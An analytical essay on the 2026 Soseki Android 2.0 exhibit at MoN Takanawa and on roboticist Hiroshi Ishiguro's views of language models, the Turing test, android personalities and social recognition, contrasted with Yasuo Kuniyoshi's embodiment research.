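From 25 July to 25 September 2026, visitors to MoN Takanawa could pay to talk with an android. The museum was showing Future of Life+, a revised version of the pavilion, and RIKEN's *The robots “aiai” exhibiting at "MoN Takanawa* (2026) announced that aiai would be there too. In a new scene lasting about three and a half minutes, five androids discussed whether they would choose a natural death or life as an android, while visitors only listened. The conversation with an android was a separate attraction with its own ticket. MoN Takanawa's *The Expo 2025 Osaka, Kansai, Japan Experience Arrives in Tokyo* (2026) had advertised it as "two-way communication" with an AI-equipped android. The android was "Soseki Android 2.0", a copy of the novelist Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916.

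Soseki had studied at Nishogakusha as a boy, and the university had the first Soseki android made for its 140th anniversary. Ishiguro's laboratory at Osaka University supervised the engineering. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper, which owns Soseki's death mask, was another partner, and the novelist's grandson supplied the voice, according to Nishogakusha University's *The Natsume Soseki Android*. The university unveiled the android on 8 December 2016. "Excuse me for remaining seated. It's been nearly 100 years, hasn't it?" the android told the press, as The Japan Times (2016) reported.

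The Soseki android had no AI. Osaka University's *Android portrait of literary legend Natsume Soseki completed* (2016) describes it as able to read from Soseki's books and reproduce his lectures. Shimada (2019), a linguist at Nishogakusha, explains in *位相論・ポライトネス理論から見た「文豪アンドロイド」の対話設計* (roughly, "Designing dialogue for a 'literary giant android'") that people wrote a script, software turned it into synthetic speech, and an operator played each line at the right moment. She compares the android to a puppet. Members of the student club later wrote many of the lines and worked the controls at readings and quizzes.

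This was fine for a lecture but failed as conversation. Shimada describes a planned experiment in which the android told people, one at a time, that it had woken after 100 years to find strange stories circulating about it. It asked them to explain how one of these had arisen. Whatever they answered, it then asked for a more concrete explanation, and after that for a more objective one. The engineers hoped a famous author's questions would draw out better and better ideas. In the trial run, people instead felt pressured or annoyed, and several said they had broken into a sweat. The android never referred to anything they had said, and it stared at them without nodding. The team had to redesign the dialogue before the real experiment.

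The first android appeared again at the Expo in a fitting role, seated at a desk in front of a bookcase and apparently working on a novel. Crumpled manuscript pages lay at its feet, and some of its air-valve equipment was disguised as a travelling bag. None of the students mentions hearing it speak.

Unlike the first one, Soseki Android 2.0 seems able to converse with visitors. According to Happyell's reviewer, it asks visitors their names and other questions, and may connect their answers to one of Soseki's novels. Visitors can also ask it questions. MoN Takanawa doesn't name the software, but answering open questions this way almost certainly requires an LLM.

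It's less clear how much of the first android was reused in the second. In early 2026 Ishiguro told Nautilus that his team was making a Geminoid of Soseki, after an argument about whether to copy the novelist's faults. Together with the "2.0", this suggests a new machine rather than the old one with new software. Neither the museum nor Nishogakusha University, which cooperated in the exhibition, says whether the second android kept the old body or the grandson's voice.

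The conversations lasted about three minutes, allowed up to three people at a time, and cost the equivalent of $6.25. The reviewer, who had been to the Expo more than 100 times, found the replies almost like those of a real person, but a less devoted visitor might have been less impressed. Three minutes is also a short test, given that ERICA's hand-written scripts could stay coherent for about ten.

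A reply can also sound natural without being true to Soseki. According to a popular story, he translated "I love you" as "the moon is beautiful". For a quiz in 2023, the students had the first android reply that it had no memory of saying this, because nobody has found reliable evidence that he did. The story probably appears many times in an LLM's training text, and an LLM could easily confirm it in Soseki's voice. Neither the museum nor Ishiguro's team has published a check of what the new android told visitors.

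## What Ishiguro says language models show about minds

Ishiguro has said a lot about whether AI resembles human intelligence, how closely his android copy resembles him, and what would make an android human. Some of his answers changed between about 2020 and 2026. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks language models are conscious.

### Before ChatGPT

In his Goethe-Institut profile from about 2020, Ishiguro warned people not to expect too much of AI because it "solves problems in a different way to humans". He said nobody should claim that AI was becoming more human or surpassing humans until researchers had studied what human intelligence is. He also distrusted AI's predictions because it relies on today's data while people keep changing. An AI that conducted job interviews would hire few black people, he said, because the data reflect past discrimination.

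He was just as wary of definitions in late 2021, when he answered written questions for *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots*. He wrote that engineers can simulate intelligence, emotion and consciousness "to some extent" without really understanding them. The interviewers reminded him that the German philosopher Markus Gabriel had told him in 2018 that humanoid robots threatened the definition of the human. Ishiguro replied that he hoped someone would show him such a definition if it existed.

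By November 2024 Ishiguro was predicting that talking robots and CG agents would become ever more humanlike. This is compatible with his earlier warning against similar-sounding claims if the warning was about how AI solves problems and the prediction was about how a talking machine seems to people. Ishiguro didn't draw this distinction himself, but most of his later remarks make more sense with it in mind.

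### The argument against the Turing test

In March 2026 Ishiguro told Nautilus that the Turing test is "meaningless". His argument was roughly this:

1. The original test uses only text, and it is easy to fool people in a text conversation.
2. Human beings also communicate through gestures, eye contact and other senses, so a text conversation leaves out much of what they are.
3. Nobody has a definition of a human being.
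4. Therefore the Turing test is meaningless.

Ishiguro is right that text makes cheating easy. Kawahara, Omichi and Takahashi (2025), in *AIは人間らしく話ができるか* (roughly, "Can AI talk like a human?"), recall the Loebner Prize, a contest for the program that conversed most like a person. Programs fooled people better when their makers added deliberate spelling mistakes. The contest came to be about refining such tricks, and it last ran in 2019.

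But this shows only that passing a text test is weak evidence. Ishiguro's step from "insufficient" to "meaningless" relies on the missing definition, which a judge in a Turing test doesn't need. The judge compares a machine with a human being and says which is which, as people recognise a friend's voice without being able to define it. Alan Turing proposed the test for a related reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003), he thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, and offered the game as a more precise replacement.

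Ishiguro's argument would also rule out his own alternative. He told Nautilus that he looks at whether people feel a "human-like presence" with a robot, and nobody has a strict definition of that either. If people can notice a human presence without defining it, Turing's judges can do the same with human conversation.

A text conversation can also reveal more than Ishiguro allows. Kawahara and colleagues found that a small robot built on ChatGPT answered questions and returned greetings well, but never asked anyone to clarify what they had said. Research they cite on 12 languages found that people do this about once every 1.4 minutes. The robot instead gave replies that seemed to fit but were sometimes wrong. A typed conversation would expose that fault just as well as a spoken one. The fault may be specific to this robot, since a designer could instruct a language model to ask when something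 is unclear.

Ishiguro told Nautilus that the disagreement was cultural. He said Europeans believe in "human divinity" and think they can define humanity, while Japanese people can feel something human in a shrine or in nature. In 2021 he had instead described his dispute with Gabriel as one between philosophers and science, not "a European thing", and expected people who thought deeply enough to reach the same conclusion. In a 2019 lecture on the Turing test, the philosopher Jos de Mul, who had visited Ishiguro's laboratory at ATR, reported both striking similarities and fundamental differences between Japanese and European views of robots. Even if the disagreement is cultural, that does not make the missing definition a better argument.

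### Adding a body to the test

In 1991, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the total Turing test as a remedy for the narrowness of text. To pass, a machine must match humans in what it perceives and physically does as well as in what it says. According to Kawahara and colleagues, the hope was that a system connecting words to senses and actions would be a better model of a mind than one that only handles symbols.

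A body does not necessarily make people harder to fool, though. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had a person speak a chatbot's words face to face with someone who did not know their source. Most of these participants did not sense they were dealing with a machine. Inverse reports another study in which a robot passed a nonverbal Turing test after researchers made its reaction times vary, as a person's do.

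Giving a machine a body also doesn't answer the philosopher John Searle's objection to judging minds by behaviour. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, answering Chinese questions by following an English manual. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese. Some critics reply that the person and the manual together understand it. Whoever is right, a total Turing test still measures only behaviour, so Searle could raise the same objection against a machine that passed it.

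Ishiguro tried a very short version of the test with Repliee Q1expo, an android copy of a television newsreader. According to Scientific American's *Android Science*, a curtain opened for two seconds and participants had to name the colour of a cloth behind it, not knowing that the android would be there too. When the android sat still, 70% realised they had seen a robot, but only 30% did when it made the small movements people make unconsciously.

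In 2011 Ishiguro presented a two-second encounter of this kind as a total Turing test, and Kawahara and colleagues cite his report as one with an autonomous android. The android was autonomous only in the sense that it performed stored movements. The result is good evidence that slight movement makes an android look alive, but nobody spoke to the android and everyone was concentrating on a cloth. Ishiguro told Scientific American that ten seconds of confusion were possible, "but a whole day is not".

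His ERICA project, which ran from 2014 to 2021, set a much harder test. Researchers would compare an autonomous android with one controlled remotely by a human, and see whether people felt the two were on the same level in a particular situation. *ERATO 石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト 事後評価（最終評価）報告書*, the final evaluation by the funding agency JST, records that the project renamed the test from the "total" to the "multimodal" Turing test. The new version focused on speech, facial expression and movement, and left out appearance. It keeps more of Turing's idea than Ishiguro's word "meaningless" suggests, because giving both speakers the same body stops the judge from telling them apart by their bodies, as Turing did by hiding them.

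The main result came from the listening trial by Inoue and colleagues, in which the hidden operator did better than ERICA's program on understanding and empathy. JST's evaluators wrote that some participants felt the program had reached the operator's level as a listener, and they asked for more objective ways of measuring human-likeness. In his final report, Ishiguro writes that quite a few people who talked with ERICA in ATR's lobby thought someone was controlling it, but he gives no number. He describes a full multimodal Turing test as future work.

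All of that was before ERICA's makers gave it a language model. *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026) applies a similar design to newer AI. Fifty people watched short clips of the same humanoid, with a cloned voice and automatically generated gestures, and judged whether a person or an AI system was controlling it. The paper treats it as unclear whether observers can reliably tell the two apart. The viewers couldn't ask the robot anything, which makes this test easier for the AI to pass than a conversation.

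### A copy more clever than Ishiguro

Ishiguro's remarks about his own android are harder to reconcile. He told Nautilus that, with an LLM, the Geminoid is "very much like me", but he also called it "more clever than me". It differs from him whenever it answers a question that he can't, since a faithful copy would have to say that it didn't know. Its general knowledge came from the language model's training text rather than from his books and interviews.

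Later in the same interview he said that "we are not ready to mimic real personalities". This contradicts his earlier claim less than it seems to, because he thinks each person has several personalities. He described the ego as "the collection of the personalities" and said that he himself may be a different person with his family, students, colleagues and company. Books and interviews mostly record his public personality. The Geminoid could therefore imitate him well when giving a lecture but have almost no material for imitating how he talks to his wife.

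Ishiguro said he had just finished his next big proposal, on "how to form the ego". Years earlier, in slides from the time of the ERICA project, he had asked the related question of who holds a person's identity, and whether he holds his own. He gave Nautilus an example of how someone else might hold part of it. When he gets drunk, he forgets what happened, but other people tell him, so the memory of his experience "is in society".

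A collection of personalities still needs something that makes it one ego. A language model can play a stern professor in one conversation and a cheerful shop assistant in the next when prompted, so if having many personalities were enough, it would already have an ego. Most people would say it lacks something, perhaps a memory that all the personalities share, or lasting relationships with the people who know each of them. Ishiguro's remark about society suggests the answer is relationships, though he did not say how an android would acquire them.

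Ishiguro expects that a robot with several personalities would make everyone understand that they have several too. Such a robot would make the idea vivid, but it wouldn't show that people work the same way, since engineers can build machines that work differently from people. In a 2014 magazine column, *ロボットメディアの将来* ("The future of robot media"), he described a more careful procedure. Researchers form a hypothesis about what would make a system more humanlike and build the system accordingly. If it does become more humanlike, they then try to test the hypothesis in brain science and cognitive science. His theory of the ego would also need to be tested in those fields.

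### Whether Soseki's android should be violent

The question of which personalities to copy became practical when Ishiguro's team began making a Geminoid of the novelist Natsume Soseki. Ishiguro told Nautilus that Soseki's writing was wonderful but his personality was "very bad", and that Soseki had been violent at home. The researchers had "a big argument" about whether the android should be violent towards its family too.

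Ishiguro proposed leaving the violence out. When a famous person dies, he said, people do not remember the bad sides, and a statue shows only the good ones. The interviewer found this reductive and told him about a friend whose father had just died, and who had told both wonderful and horrible stories about him, with love and hate. Ishiguro then gave a different reason, that his team lacked the technology to copy several personalities. If they had it, he said, they would "of course" make a more realistic Soseki.

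The statue argument and the technical one lead to different androids. If an android of a dead writer should be like a statue, better technology gives no reason to add his faults. But if only technical limits keep his faults out, the team will have the same dispute again once those limits are gone. The claim that people forget the bad sides of the famous dead is also doubtful, since Ishiguro and his colleagues were arguing about Soseki's more than a century after he died.

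An android could also talk about what Soseki did to his family without doing it to anyone. It would then neither hit people nor mislead them, although his descendants might reasonably object. Ishiguro gave another reason for leaving out some human qualities when he discussed an android that recited poems on stage. He thinks "a bit less humanity" helps the audience use its imagination, which is a better reason in theatre than in research into what a human being is.

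### Becoming human through recognition

In 2021 Ishiguro predicted that people would one day accept more expressive and autonomous robots as human beings, and would then give them suitable rights, or at least treat them with care and not destroy them. By August 2026 he had gone further, saying that acceptance makes an android human.

He set out the argument in his conversation with the musician Kitagawa for MoN Takanawa. He said that medicine has no strict definition of a human being and keeps changing the one it uses, but that human rights exist and society grants them. He concluded that the only way to become human is to be recognised by society, and that androids, like people, will become human when humans want them. Kitagawa, thinking of the grandmother in the Expo film, said that a grandchild's wish could not be enough and that a whole society had to be involved. Ishiguro agreed that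 the same was true of human beings, who live by interacting with many others and recognising one another.

This works fairly well as an account of legal status, which a parliament can give to a company and could give to an android, but much less well as an account of what a human being is, because recognition can be mistaken. In an undated lecture that Fujitsu published, Ishiguro described how audiences respond to his android copies of a famous comic storyteller and a television personality. He said that everyone notices the robot at first, but once the talk draws them in, they no longer care whether it is one. If an audience can forget what it is talking to, a whole society could too. Weizenbaum's warning about ELIZA was about this kind of absorption.

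Societies can also withhold recognition unjustly. Slave-owning societies denied rights to the people they enslaved, and the obvious objection is that those people were human all along. Someone who thinks recognition makes a person human cannot make that objection and needs another reason why the slave owners were wrong.

Ishiguro did not discuss these objections. Judging by his other remarks, he would probably ask what definition would make a society mistaken in accepting androids. About slavery, he could say that enslaved people recognised one another as human and were part of society too, so their owners' view was never that of the whole society. This is an inference, but it fits his emphasis on mutual recognition. But androids would then have to recognise people in return, and telling whether an LLM recognises people or only writes what someone who did would say requires knowing something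 about its mind.

Ishiguro would probably approach consciousness in a similar way. In the 2014 column he wrote that robots might offer a glimpse of the answers to hard questions about consciousness and mind, which he traced to human sociality. On that view, whether an LLM is conscious would be partly a question about how people live with it, though this too is an inference from a column written long before ChatGPT. His laboratory does study the human side of that question. Osaka University's publication list includes a 2025 paper by Sakamoto, Uchida, Ban and Ishiguro on what leads people to attribute subjective opinions to conversational robots, which researchers can study without deciding whether the robots have any.

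### A song for one person

Kitagawa also asked Ishiguro about AI and music, since a program can now produce something that sounds like a new Beatles song. Ishiguro answered that AI can use vast amounts of data to make an average song that many people will like, but that making something for a particular person is something "only that individual can do".

He compared music with shogi, or Japanese chess. Nobody can beat AI at shogi any more, he said, but people still play it and get excited about professional matches. He had been even more positive in the Goethe-Institut profile, saying that AI's analysis had made shogi more interesting and encouraged human players to aim higher.

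If Ishiguro means that AI cannot produce a song that suits one person, he is probably wrong. A language model can use whatever its user tells it about the listener, such as her name, her job and the joke she always makes. His claim is stronger if he means that it matters who made the song. He called empathy the foundation of communication and said that a song sung for someone else will never lose its power. A father may treasure his daughter's clumsy birthday song and not care about a better one from a program, however capable the program is.

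But in the same conversation Ishiguro said he did not understand why people distinguish between AI and humans at all, and his point about songs depends on that distinction. His own theory also implies that the point may be true only temporarily, because once society recognises an android as human, its song for someone would presumably count as much as anyone else's.

### Kuniyoshi's different use for a body

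Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs the University of Tokyo's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, also thinks that text is not enough, but for a different reason. In his June 2024 slides, *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* (roughly, "Towards next-generation AI that truly benefits people"), he writes that current AI does not understand meaning, or whether its results are good or bad. Its makers optimise it for its training data, and outside that data it may fail without warning and in ways alien to people.

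Kuniyoshi's remedy begins with embodiment, which for him means more than attaching a physical interface through which AI can sense and act. A body limits everything its owner does in a consistent way. An elbow, for example, bends in only one direction, which makes some movements easy and others impossible before any learning takes place. Kuniyoshi thinks such constraints could keep an AI's behaviour within certain standards even in situations it was never trained for. If its body were humanlike, the constraints could also give it a basis for empathy with people.

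For this to work, the body has to come early. In Kuniyoshi's account of human development, the spinal cord first drives spontaneous movements in the fetus, and the body turns these into many patterns. The brain organises itself around the patterns, and only then takes control of the movements and explores further. His group simulated this process with a model fetus that has 390 muscles, 3,000 touch sensors and 2.6 million neurons, and compared the body maps that formed in its simulated brain inside and outside the womb.

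He thinks morality, too, may start in the body. He cites experiments by Kanakogi and colleagues in which six-month-old infants, who cannot yet talk, preferred a character who stopped an attack. Kuniyoshi calls this a world that comes before language and is separate from that of LLMs. He accepts that nobody has worked out how bodily feeling leads to moral judgement, and presents his own account as a hypothesis. In *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment*, Kuniyoshi (2025) extended the idea of the body to internal organs, metabolism and interaction with others, which he thinks an AI needs if it is to share human values. Moriyama (2026) reports in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* that he continued this line of argument in a lecture on 13 November 2026, naming embodiment, cognitive development and humanity as the areas in which Japan could find an advantage over the United States and China.

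Geminoid HI-6 was built in the opposite order. Its language model learned from text, and other people had already designed its body. Its silicone face affects the person looking at it, which is what Ishiguro wants from a body, but the model learned what words mean without it. Kuniyoshi would probably regard the face as little more than an interface. His own evidence is still far from conversation, since a simulated fetus that forms a map of its body does not understand sentences either.
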